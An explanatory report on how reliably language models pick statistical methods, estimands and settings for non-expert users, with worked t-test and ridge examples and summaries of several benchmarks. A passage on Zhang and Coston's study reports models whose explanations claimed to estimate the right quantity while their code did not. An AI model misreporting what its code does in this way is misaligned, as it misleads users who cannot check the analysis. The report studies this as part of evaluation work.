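# When a Language Model Chooses the Statistical Method and Settings for a Non-Expert: How Reliable Is It?

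## What does a language model decide when it analyses data for a non-expert?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write prose and code in response to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Because these products can also run the code they write, a person can upload a spreadsheet, ask a question about it in plain language and get a chart, a number and a conclusion within minutes. Until recently, they would have had to learn some statistics or find a colleague who had.

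Non-expert users can say what they want to know but cannot judge whether a statistical method is right for it, so they have the least protection if the model chooses the wrong one. Many of them are scientists. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Selecting Appropriate Statistical Tests* reports that training programmes often concentrate on the subject and on experimental technique, with little formal teaching in applied statistics. As a result, investigators struggle to match a test to their study design, sample size and type of variable.

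A language model makes choices that the user did not know existed, whether the user only asks it for advice and runs the analysis elsewhere or hands the whole job to an agent. An agent is a language model that writes and runs code, step by step, to finish a task. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) describes it as a model operating through a "harness" of instructions, tools, memory and controls, which determines what information reaches the model and how the user takes part.

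### What a plain question leaves open

Suppose a nurse has blood pressure readings for a few patients, before and after a course of tablets, and asks a language model whether the treatment worked. The request contains almost none of the decisions that an analysis needs, so the language model has to make any that the user does not. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used language models to recompute the results of published studies. Their instructions included a warning that a claim like "X increases Y" "rarely pins down a single analysis", since the subsample, the outcome, the statistical model and the control variables all stay open.

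An analyst should state the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, before choosing a method. The nurse's question could refer to the average fall in blood pressure among these patients, or to the share of them whose pressure drops below some clinical limit. The nurse probably wants to know how much lower the pressure is than it would have been without the tablets, but a table of before-and-after readings is not enough to estimate that, because blood pressure also falls for other reasons. Patients get used to the cuff or change their diet, and those selected because of one high reading tend to have a lower one next time. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* points out that study design may matter more than model fitting for questions of cause and effect. A larger sample does not correct a systematic defect in how the observations came into the dataset.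 A language model that goes straight to a test has in effect chosen the average fall as the estimand, but it may still write that the treatment worked.

Researchers who plan a trial are much more explicit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with biology tasks, fixed its main estimand in advance. This was the difference between the two groups in the proportion of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. The plan also named events that could complicate the comparison, such as participants dropping out or departing from the protocol.

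An analysis also requires choosing variables. Blood pressure comes as two numbers, and a clinic may take several readings per visit, so someone or something must decide which number to use and how to combine the readings. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) gives the example "Asia is cheaper but more crowded". Before software can test this claim, someone or something must choose the columns that stand for "cheap" and the level at which to define a region. Such choices can reverse an answer. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no training or professional experience in data science or visualisation question ChatGPT about a dataset on films or cars. Two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings over the years, but one showed the yearly mean and the other the yearly total, and the trends ran in opposite directions. A total can rise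 while a mean falls if the number of films grows. ChatGPT often made such choices without disclosing them.

Exclusions determine which rows are analysed. They often matter because they change the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the data if there were no real difference. The R Project's *Student's t-Test*, the manual page for the most common test in the free statistical programming language R, compares two lists of numbers that differ clearly, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Adding the value 200 to the second list raises the p-value to 0.12, so the difference is no longer statistically significant. The column alone can't show whether the 200 is a typing error or a real patient's value. The same page warns that the test drops missing values "silently".

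Every method also brings assumptions, the conditions that must hold for its result to be trustworthy. *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models* lists common ones: that the data follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, that groups vary to the same degree, and that observations are independent. It also warns that language models may overlook assumptions unless the user's instructions point to them. Choosing a method whose assumptions the data do not meet is an applicability error. The researchers in the biology trial nearly made this error when they planned a test that works well only with large numbers. Because they knew of this requirement, they saw that too few participants had succeeded and switched to a test suited to small counts before they knew who had been in which group.

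Some methods need hyperparameters, which are settings that someone fixes before fitting a model, such as the number of clusters to look for or the strength of the penalty in ridge regression, which shrinks estimated effects towards zero. Bayesian methods need a prior distribution, a mathematical statement of what is plausible before seeing the data. The nurse's question may need neither, but it does need a threshold for drawing a conclusion. Many fields conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, but a fall in blood pressure can be significant by this standard and still be too small to matter to a patient.

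Even when the estimand is fixed beforehand, the model must make most of the decisions on this list. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave agents the hypothesis, the dataset and the estimand. The agents still had to clean the data, transform variables, deal with missing values, select control variables, and choose the model's form and the estimation method.

### Five patients and two tests

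Let the nurse's spreadsheet hold five patients.

| Patient | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 137 | 3 |
| 2 | 150 | 146 | 4 |
| 3 | 160 | 157 | 3 |
| 4 | 170 | 165 | 5 |
| 5 | 180 | 177 | 3 |

A paired t-test uses the last column. The mean fall is 3.6, and the falls vary little around it (standard deviation 0.89). Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.40, which measures how much the mean would vary from sample to sample. The test statistic t is the mean divided by its standard error, 3.6 / 0.40 = 9.0, and the p-value is about 0.001.

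A two-sample t-test ignores the last column. It treats the ten readings as if they came from ten different people, five measured before treatment and five after. The difference between the two means is still 3.6, but the test compares that difference with the variation between patients, whose readings run from 140 to 180. The standard error is 9.96, so t is 3.6 / 9.96, or about 0.36, and the p-value is about 0.7. The 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the fall) runs from a rise of 19 to a fall of 27. The paired test gave a fall of between 2.5 and 4.7.

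The two-sample test is an applicability error here because it assumes independent observations, and two readings from one patient are not independent. The error is easy to make in R, where the setting for a paired test is off by default, so code that simply passes the two columns to the function runs the wrong test. Neither test produces an error message. R names the test it ran, but that helps only a reader who knows which one to expect. The nurse sees a tidy result and is told that the treatment made no significant difference.

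The same five people sat for both readings, and that fact settles the choice. Column headings such as "before" and "after" are a strong hint, but a file with two unlabelled columns gives none. Maastricht University publishes a prompt that students can paste into a chatbot to find a method for their master's thesis. Before recommending anything, the prompt makes the model ask whether the observations are independent or whether some are, for instance, measurements from the same subject, which a non-expert can answer. The prompt is a small example of encoded expert knowledge, meaning expertise that a model draws on from its trained weights, its instructions, documents it reads or fixed rules in its software.

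### Wrong, defensible and arbitrary choices

Unlike pairing, many choices have no single right answer. Five patients are too few to show whether the falls follow a normal distribution, so a statistician might use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead of the paired t-test. It ranks the falls by size rather than averaging them. According to the R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, it tests whether the distribution of differences is symmetric about a given value, which here is zero. The documentation for SciPy, a widely used Python library, describes it as a counterpart of the paired t-test that does not assume a normal distribution. Competent statisticians would accept either test for this question and these data.

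For the nurse's patients, the t-test result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the signed-rank result is not. If the tablets did nothing, each patient's reading would be as likely to rise as to fall, so all 32 possible patterns of rises and falls would be equally likely. All five readings fell. The chance of five falls or five rises is 2 in 32, or 0.0625, which is the smallest two-sided p-value the signed-rank test can give with five patients.

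The calculation also depends on software conventions. Three of the five falls are equal, and software has handled such ties in different ways. According to a rule quoted in *Stats Package Fix* on an R mailing list, older versions of R switched to an approximation when there were ties and, by default, applied a small adjustment called a continuity correction. The R Project (2025) has since made the exact calculation possible. SciPy also gives the exact figure by default for so few patients, but if a programmer requests its approximation, it leaves out the correction.

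| Analysis of the five patients | p-value | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.001 | yes |
| Two-sample t-test (wrong here) | 0.73 | no |
| Signed-rank test, exact | 0.0625 | no |
| Signed-rank test, approximation with correction | 0.054 | no |
| Signed-rank test, approximation without correction | 0.039 | yes |

With five patients, the exact figure is better than either approximation, so a statistician would not give the last three rows equal weight. But whether to apply the correction is nearly a matter of taste, and that choice changes whether the result is statistically significant. In larger datasets, defensible choices about outliers, transformations and confounders can have the same effect, as *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) notes. Teams of human analysts have also reached different conclusions from the same dataset.

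Dobler, Binder and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a set of published recurrence rates for an early form of breast cancer and asked for a pooled estimate, with the instruction "Decide all methodological questions yourself". They did ten runs, each a complete execution of the request from prompt to reported result. Some runs gave confidence intervals that extended below zero, which is wrong because a rate can't be negative. Several mathematical transformations would have prevented this, and any of them would have been defensible. The model also switched to a different kind of pooling based on a measure of disagreement between the studies. Six runs set the threshold at "50% or more" and four at "more than 50%", which is an arbitrary choice. The researchers add that methodologists usually advise against using such a cut-off. The model dates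 from April 2025, so its error rate is a poor guide to those of current models, but current models face the same choices.

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) similarly sorts analysts' decisions into three types. In the first, evidence or theory makes one option better. In the second, the options probably differ in quality, but nobody knows enough to say which is best. In the third, the options are equivalent for practical purposes. The paper's argument for separating these types is directly relevant to protecting a non-expert.

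A popular remedy for hidden choices is multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible combination of choices and reporting the whole spread of results. It works well for arbitrary choices but misleads when some of the options are wrong. Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated 300 people in whom inflammation raised depression with a true effect of 0.20, then ran 1,216 combinations of measures, control variables and outlier rules. The median estimate was 0.01. Half of the combinations controlled for fatigue, which in the simulation was a consequence of both inflammation and depression, and controlling for a shared consequence distorts the estimated effect. After reasoning through each choice, Del Giudice and Gangestad kept two sets of six analyses. When a choice has a wrong answer, a person or program therefore needs to check it against the relevant fact or rule, and reporting a wide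 spread of results does not replace that check.

A check for errors finds nothing when the model has picked one of two or more defensible alternatives. The user then needs to be told that there was a choice, and to see the results of each alternative when they differ. Sometimes only the user can choose. For example, whether the mean or the total film budget matters depends on why they asked. Users can override the model's choice by replacing it with their own, but if they never learn that there was a choice, they are left with deference, which means adopting the model's choice because the model proposed it.

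Arbitrary choices should be made before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it is tempting to try one convention after another until the p-value drops below 0.05, which is called p-hacking. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* warns that language models make p-hacking much easier, and concludes that researchers should choose the test themselves, in advance, rather than delegate the choice. Choosing in advance is good advice for everyone, but non-experts don't know enough to choose the test themselves.

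### Who hands these choices over

The best recent figures describe researchers, who generally know more statistics than the non-experts this report is about. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The most common use was writing code to analyse data, reported by 97% of agent users and 77% of other AI users. Getting advice on methods was also common. Use of agents ranged from 39% among economists to 6% in public health and 4% in education. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, recruited people for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts.

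Most researchers who program with AI use an ordinary chat window. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 61.7% of 506 such researchers named ChatGPT as their main tool. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) also found a preference for general chatbots in a browser, and specialised programming tools were least common in psychology, the social sciences and a mixed group of other fields. When many researchers rely on the same model, it can make the same mistake for many of them at once, which is called correlated error.

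Companies and universities are also building tools for people who do not program. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) describes commercial agents from Fabi and V7 that take questions in plain language; V7's agent takes questions about spreadsheets that the user uploads. *SurroPilot* (2026) presents a system for clinicians who want to know whether an early measurement can stand in for the final outcome of a clinical trial. The clinicians describe their variables and the study's background in words, without specifying a statistical model. The language model helps select variables and writes code, but a fixed statistical engine runs the main analysis, which leaves fewer choices to the language model and the user.

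Novices sometimes leave choices to the model when they could specify more themselves. In 23 of the 60 sessions that Lee and colleagues recorded, the participant gave no explicit specification for a chart and asked no question about the output. People may not notice how much they have left to the model. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), chatbot users tried a tool that traced which parts of a result came from them and which from the model. One user agreed with the final outputs and realised only then that the model had made the small decisions.

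## How often does the model choose an analysis that fits the question and the data?

Language models usually choose a suitable analysis when the question is precise, the data are clean and a standard textbook test exists. They do worse when the data break a common assumption, and they are least predictable when the question itself is the difficult part. An analyst must first recognise what kind of problem the question poses and which columns are relevant, then choose a method whose assumptions the data meet. Otherwise, a sound method may be applied to the wrong problem and give a precise answer to something the user did not ask.

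### Recognising the problem

Most tests of language models skip this stage by telling the model what to estimate. *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces StatFormBench, which tests it directly. Its 1,013 cases come from five statistics textbooks and a library of data science cases. For each case, the model must name the type of statistical problem, pick out the relevant variables and state the role of each, such as the outcome. The problem types form 20 broad categories and 85 detailed ones.

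The researchers tested 14 models. With no worked examples in the prompt, the best model put 72.0% of cases in the right detailed category. The best score for choosing variables, which measures how much the model's set overlapped with the correct set, was 63.2. No model was consistently best at both tasks. More elaborate prompts gave small or inconsistent gains.

A random guess among 85 categories would be right about once in 85 attempts, so 72% reflects a good deal of statistical knowledge, but the best model still misclassified more than a quarter of the cases. Some of its mistakes may be harmless, such as confusing two closely related kinds of regression. Others would ruin the analysis, such as treating the nurse's before-and-after readings as if they came from two separate groups of patients. Adding a variable that doesn't belong can be just as damaging, as adding fatigue was in the simulation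 of inflammation and depression.

Textbook cases are probably easier for a model than real requests. Textbook writers use each case to illustrate a technique, so the wording tends to contain the facts that point to that technique. A non-expert user doesn't know which facts those are and may leave them out, or mention them without seeing why they matter.

### Recorded outcomes and outcomes without help

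Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, studied prediction tasks in which past decisions may have affected the recorded outcome, a problem that is easy to miss. Suppose a county runs a hotline for reports about children at risk, and staff must decide which reports to investigate. The county could use its records to predict whether anyone will report the same child again within six months. But it investigated some of the families in those records and offered them counselling and home visits, which may have prevented a second report.

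Suppose the county helped 50 of 100 high-risk children, and the risk of a second report is 10% with help and 40% without it. The records then show second reports for 5 of the 50 children who got help and 20 of the 50 who did not, or 25% overall. A prediction program that learns from all the records will estimate this group's risk at 25%.

A second group, which the county never helped, has a risk of 30%. The program ranks this group as more urgent, although the first group would be worse off if the county ignored both. The children who benefit most from help look safe because they received it. If the county followed the program's ranking, it would stop investigating the families that investigation had helped.

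In Zhang and Coston's notation, X is what the county knows about a child before deciding whether to intervene, and Y is the recorded outcome. T is 1 if the county intervened and 0 if it did not. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have had without intervention, which nobody can observe for children who received it. E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome among children with characteristics X, which is 25% in the example. E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome these children would have had without intervention, which is 40%. Staff deciding whether to intervene need to know E[Y(0) | X].

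The gap also exists in real data. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, investigated about half of the reports in one dataset, and 25% of the children had a second report. Zhang and Coston estimate that this would have been 30% if the county had investigated none of the reports and 20% if it had investigated all of them.

The simplest correction is to train the prediction program only on children who got no help:

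E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality holds only if, among children with the same characteristics X, the county's decision was unrelated to how they would have fared without help. Statisticians call this assumption conditional ignorability. The second equality holds because, for a child who got no help, the recorded outcome is the outcome without help. The data must also include, for every kind of child the program will score, some who got no help.

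In the example, 20 of the 50 children without help had a second report, which gives the correct figure of 40%. If staff had chosen the worst-off children for help using signs missing from the records, the remaining 50 would be milder cases and 40% would be too low. No calculation on the recorded data alone can rule this out.

Zhang and Coston accepted two other corrections. The program can learn from all the children, with the county's decision as an input, and then predict with that input set to "no help" for every child. Or it can give each child who got no help a weight of one divided by the probability of getting none, and give the others a weight of zero. Here that probability is 0.5, so each child without help counts twice, and 20 second reports become 40 out of 100. All of these corrections are small changes to ordinary code, but the analyst has to see that they are needed.

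### What the models did with and without guidance

The experiment used child welfare, healthcare and employment settings. In the healthcare setting, the outcome was a patient's medical costs and the intervention was a programme of extra care. In the employment setting, the outcome was earnings and the intervention was job training. Each request described the task, explained the columns, showed ten example rows and asked for code.

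The child-welfare request already included the facts that families under investigation received services and that the predictions would "inform future screening decisions", but not the conclusion that these two facts made the recorded outcome the wrong thing to predict.

Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of each request, with different amounts of guidance, and sent every version 30 times per dataset to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested six older models in August 2026 and five newer ones in late September. A language model graded the code without running it. Its grades on whether the code estimated the right quantity matched an author's in 104 of 105 responses in the main check on newer models.

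The table gives the percentage of responses whose code estimated the outcome without intervention. The older models' figure comes before the slash and the newer models' figure after it.

| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 23 | 0 / 2 | 20 / 78 |
| Practical context | 51 / 100 | 57 / 99 | 51 / 99 |
| Context and a brief statement of the target | 56 / 99 | 67 / 99 | 79 / 100 |
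| Context and a fuller statement of the target | 68 / 100 | 72 / 99 | 78 / 100 |
| Target in mathematical notation, with its assumption | 93 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Instruction to train only on people without the intervention | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Target, assumption and instruction together | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

Without guidance, the older models failed in all 349 child-welfare and healthcare responses. The newer models did better, but unevenly. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7, GPT-6 Sol in 3, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. The ranking was almost the same on a second set of invented child-welfare records. A non-expert's choice among leading chatbots may therefore determine whether the analysis is suitable, even if they don't realize it.

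The 78% figure for employment may overstate how well these models would do with an unpublished spreadsheet. Researchers who study cause and effect have worked with these job-training data for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models saw that research in training. To make the data harder to recognise, Zhang and Coston renamed the columns and altered the numbers. Only 1.6% of the newer models' responses named the source or related research, but a model can draw on a familiar example without naming it, so the low rate doesn't rule out their suspicion.

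The 2% in healthcare is less serious than it looks, because only about 0.9% of the patients were in the care programme. Suppose patients cost $10,000 each without the programme and $5,000 with it. At that rate of enrolment, the recorded average would be $9,955, very close to the correct $10,000. The error would matter more among the sickest patients if the programme enrolled many of them. But the models were given only ten rows, too few to show that the gap was small.

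With practical context, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses. In child welfare, the context said that investigation might protect children and that the finished program should not ask whether the county had investigated, because staff would decide that after seeing the score. A caseworker knows this without training in statistics. However, the researchers knew which facts to include, and they added that the model could use the past decision while learning, which nearly gives away the answer. The result suggests that users of newer models need not know the method, but may still need to know which facts to mention.

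The older models used the same context correctly only about half the time. They became reliable when the prompt stated the target in mathematical notation or told them which records to use, but a user who can write such a prompt has already done the part of the analysis that needs a statistician.

### Naming the problem without solving it

Many of the newer models' unguided responses explained that past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, but then supplied code that did not account for this. This happened in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses (57%), 60 of 150 healthcare responses (40%) and 21 of 150 employment responses (14%). Of GPT-6 Astra's 30 child-welfare responses, 28 described the problem and none corrected it. One employment response stated that its program "predicts outcomes under the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment" and did not estimate earnings without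 training.

Such a response is partly defensible, because the child-welfare request literally asked for a prediction of the recorded column. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the response also included a plain warning that its predictions were not the risk without intervention. A statistician would read that warning and ask for different code, but a non-expert with a working program that gives every child a risk score can't easily tell that a sentence about historical screening practices makes the scores unfit for their purpose.

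Even if a plain warning counts as acceptable, the newer models fell short in 53 of the 150 unguided child-welfare responses, or about a third. Of the rest, 34 had suitable code and 63 had a plain warning. In healthcare, 87 of 150 responses neither corrected the problem nor mentioned it.

Some responses claimed to solve a problem that their code did not address. One trained its prediction program on data from all the children but described it as ranking cases by their risk if the county did not step in. Zhang and Coston counted a response as misleading if it claimed to estimate the right quantity but its code was unsuitable or its explanation misdescribed the code. Among older models, 3.8% of responses were misleading without guidance and 8.1% with practical context. The context seems to have changed these models' descriptions of their code more readily than the code itself. Among newer models,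 misleading claims almost disappeared when the prompt gave context, occurring in 2 of 1,350 responses.

A user might ask the model whether its analysis is sound. For the older models in child welfare, Zhang and Coston asked which children's outcomes the program had learned from, and how confident the model was that this choice avoided distortion from the services. The model could answer "N/A" if it had not tried to avoid the distortion. It did so for 306 of the 410 responses with unsuitable code, so the question exposed most of the errors. But it gave the same answer for 104 of the 830 responses with suitable code. The answers also depended on the format. In 331 cases, the model answered "N/A" when the researchers asked for a percentage, but gave a level of confidence when they offered categories such as "somewhat confident". A user who knew to ask this question would also have already spotted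 the problem.

Even when their code was correct, the models usually did not state the assumptions behind the method. When the prompt told them to use only people without the intervention as training data, just 2.4% of the older models' suitable responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption. A user given none would not learn, for example, that the estimate fails if staff chose whom to help using information missing from the records.

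The experiment covers only one kind of flaw, and the models worked from a single message. They could not run their code or ask the user questions. Correcting this flaw also does not fix others. In healthcare, for example, medical cost is a poor measure of medical need, so even a perfect prediction of what patients would cost without the programme could direct help to the wrong people.

### Choosing a method whose assumptions hold

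Once the problem is clear, the model still has to pick a method that the data allow. *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced StatQA, the best-known early test of this ability. For each question, the researchers first chose a statistical method and some columns from a real table, and a program checked that the data met the method's requirements for sample size, data type and normal distribution. They then wrote a question whose correct answer was that method. StatQA has 11,623 questions on describing data, correlation, tables of categories, the shape of distributions and differences in variance.

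The models received the column names, the number of rows, the type of data and a note on whether each column followed a normal distribution, but not the tables themselves. An answer counted as correct only if it included all the relevant columns and every method that applied, with no wrong choices.

On a representative sample of 1,163 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 44.23% unaided. It scored 64.83% when the prompt included a worked example and written rules on when each method applies, the best result for any model without extra training. Unaided, it scored 86% on describing data but less than 20% on tables of categories, where the usual question is whether two classifications, such as sex and smoking, are related.

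Zhu and colleagues also gave 117 of the questions to six postgraduate students, three of them in statistics. The statistics students scored 23.28% without reference material and 53.45% when they could consult the rules. The other three scored 18.10% and 34.48% under the same conditions.

The students and the language models made different kinds of errors. The students most often confused the type of task, for instance by choosing a test that compares how much two groups vary when the question was whether two quantities rise together. The models, except the weakest, seldom did this. They chose a correlation method for a question about correlation, but made applicability errors, such as choosing a coefficient that assumes a normal distribution for a column described as not normal. These errors remained common even when the prompt contained the rules.

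This pattern is awkward for non-experts because an applicability error produces a relevant answer from an unsuitable method, so they have little reason to suspect it, whereas they can often see when an answer is about the wrong thing. The human results in the comparison are weak evidence, though, because each group had only three students.

StatQA counted an answer as correct only if it listed every suitable method, but a user needs only one. If two tests suit the data, a model that names only one of them fails the question but still gives the user a suitable method. The 64.83% score therefore does not mean that one user in three would have received an invalid analysis. Statistics students also scored low, which suggests that the format is hard. The test was too easy in another respect, because the models did not have to check for themselves whether the data were normal.

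StatQA's published results come from 2024 models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. A Stanford database entry, AIMS's *StatQA*, lists the test as not saturated, meaning its scores still separate strong systems from weak ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which combined three multiple-choice statistics exams, newer models generally beat older ones from the same family, but even the best model, Grok 4.3, got 78.1% of the questions right. The weakest, Gemini 2.0, got 54.8%.

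### Running the whole test on real data

Unlike an exam question, P-Bench requires the model to open a file, notice that something is wrong with it and act on that. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) assembled the benchmark's 425 tasks from economics and biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives an agent a scientific question, a dataset and a description of the data, but no method. The agent writes and runs R code, then reports its method, a p-value and whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

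The researchers classed 203 P-Bench tasks as easy and 222 as hard. Hard tasks either require a method that needs careful setup, such as Cox regression (which models the time until an event), or include data in which the researchers planted a flaw. P-Bench covers 17 kinds of method, and none accounts for more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't do well by always running the same test.

Miao and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. The lenient score asks only whether the agent reached the same decision as the reference analysis. The strict score also requires a similar p-value. To compare p-values fairly, the researchers converted each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve that corresponds to it:

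z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The agent's z-score had to be within 0.5 of the reference, which leaves a fair amount of room even under the strict score. If the reference p-value is 0.01, for example, any p-value from about 0.002 to 0.038 passes.

| Model | Easy, lenient | Easy, strict | Hard, lenient | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
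| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, was the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison. Over all 425 tasks, it reached the reference decision about 75% of the time and a similar p-value about 47% of the time. On hard tasks, it reached the reference decision 58.3% of the time, which is poor because a coin toss would match a yes-or-no decision half the time. Repeating the analysis helped only a little. At least one of three runs met the strict standard on 39.2% of the hard tasks, so most of the failures were not just occasional slips.

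In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity, the share of a sample that consists of cancer cells. A few extreme values made the two appear strongly related. GPT-5.4 identified these values but still ran an ordinary linear regression and reported a significant result. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship. Zhang and Coston similarly found responses that described a problem but left it in the code.

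Few of the failures involved the wrong statistical method, so a user who checks only which method was used would miss most of them. Miao and colleagues examined one run per task by the smaller version of their agent, Fisher-R1. It failed the strict standard on 213 tasks. In 78 of these it set up the statistical model or study design incorrectly, and only 29 of the 78 involved the wrong method. Another 65 failures came from mishandling flawed data. The agent met the strict standard on 57.2% of tasks with clean data and 23.1% of tasks with planted flaws.

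Training can reduce these weaknesses. Miao and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-Coder, a small model with freely available weights, and trained it on invented datasets whose correct analysis they knew. They first trained it on 3,851 worked analyses by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then rewarded it when its own analyses produced p-values close to the correct ones. The resulting model, Fisher-R1, matched or beat GPT-5.4 on most measures. On StatQA, extra training similarly raised a small version of Meta's LLaMA-3 to 77.13%, above GPT-4o. General-purpose models may therefore improve quickly if their developers train them on this kind of task. P-Bench has no results for the models that Zhang and Coston tested in September 2026, so GPT-5.4's scores probably underestimate how well the best current models would do.

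### When more than one answer is right

All these percentages depend on someone's decision about which answer is right. *StatABench* (2026) points out that real analyses often start from underspecified questions, which can have several defensible answers.

Suppose P-Bench included the nurse's five patients, with the paired t-test as the reference (p = 0.001). An agent that chose the signed-rank test would report a p-value of 0.0625 and no significant result. It would fail both scores, although competent statisticians would accept its choice. An agent that wrongly treated the readings as coming from ten different people would also fail both, so the scores would not distinguish a defensible choice from a serious error.

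If the signed-rank test is the reference instead, the agent with the blunder passes the lenient score, because its p-value of 0.73 leads to the same decision of no significant result. An invalid analysis can thus pass the lenient score by happening to reach the right verdict, while a valid one can fail the strict score. GPT-5.4's rate of acceptable analyses on the hard tasks could be higher or lower than its strict score of 30.5%, and P-Bench can't establish the actual rate.

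Miao and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty. They gave Fisher-R1 no reward for choosing a particular method, because several methods may be defensible for the same task. Instead, they rewarded closeness to the reference p-value, reasoning that an unsuitable method will usually miss it. That is reasonable for large, clean datasets, where defensible methods tend to agree, but less convincing for small or messy ones, where a non-expert most needs help. The reference itself is a published or taught analysis. Expert reviewers checked that each task matched its source, but this doesn't rule out a better analysis.

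P-Bench also fixes the hypothesis and the significance threshold in advance. It does not test whether an agent adjusts for running many tests at once or considers whether a significant effect is large enough to matter. Real users leave these decisions open too.

The estimand can be just as debatable. In the employment setting, Zhang and Coston counted code as correct if it predicted earnings without training, which suits an agency that wants to help the people with the worst prospects. They note that an agency might prefer to help those who would gain most from training. Someone with poor prospects may gain little, so that agency would need to estimate the difference between earnings with and without training. The agency's aim was not clear from the unguided request. Their choice is easier to defend in child welfare, where staff want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

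A good statistician would deal with this uncertainty by asking questions. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* describes how statistical consultants stay open to revising how the problem is defined, which information is relevant and what conclusions the data can support. They also ask whether the data are relevant to the problem at all, which the statistician Colin Mallows called the "zeroth problem". In the paper's view, users should not have to spot a measurement problem before the agent raises it.

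None of the main experiments on method choice included a user whom the model could ask questions. Zhu and colleagues required an answer in a fixed format, and Zhang and Coston sent the model a single message. P-Bench counts any response without a readable final answer as incorrect, so an agent that stopped to ask the nurse whether both readings came from the same patient would fail the task.

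## How good are the hyperparameters and priors it suggests?

After choosing a method, the user often still has to set a number, such as the strength of a penalty or how many groups to look for. Language models usually suggest reasonable values. In prediction tasks, their suggestions do about as well as good defaults, and an automated search usually matches or beats the suggestions given enough tries. Suggestions are harder to trust in clustering, where no score reliably identifies a bad setting. Suggested priors tend to get the direction of an effect right but are often too narrow or too wide.

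### What one setting does

Ridge regression fits a line but penalises steep slopes. With one variable x and an outcome y, both measured from their averages, it picks the slope b that minimises

Σ(y − bx)² + λb²

The first term is the squared error of the line's predictions. The second is the penalty, and the hyperparameter λ sets its strength. Calculus gives the solution:

slope = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

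Suppose Σxy = 20 and Σx² = 10, and the analyst held back one observation, with x = 2 and y = 3, to see how well each line predicts it.

| λ | Slope | Prediction at x = 2 | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 2.64 |

A small penalty improves the prediction here because, without one, the slope partly fits noise in the sample. But at λ = 100 the slope is almost zero, and a user who asked how strongly x and y are related would conclude that they are hardly related.

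The strength of the penalty depends on the software's formula and the units of the data as well as on λ. Some formulas average the squared errors instead of adding them up, which in effect multiplies λ by the number of observations. With five observations, λ = 1 then gives a slope of 20 / (10 + 5) = 1.33 instead of 1.82. Recording x in centimetres instead of metres makes Σx² 10,000 times larger, so λ = 1 has almost no effect. If a language model suggests a typical textbook λ, that value can therefore be much too large or too small when the user's software or units differ from the textbook's.

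### How analysts normally choose a setting

One held-back observation is too few to settle the choice of λ, so analysts use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts. For each candidate λ, they fit the line on four parts and measure its error on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test once. They then average the five errors and keep the λ with the lowest average.

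A method with five settings and ten possible values for each has 100,000 combinations. Grid search tries every combination, and random search tries a random selection. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores of the combinations tried so far and uses it to pick a promising one to try next. Because the best of many scores is partly due to luck, analysts should then measure the chosen combination's accuracy on data not used in the search.

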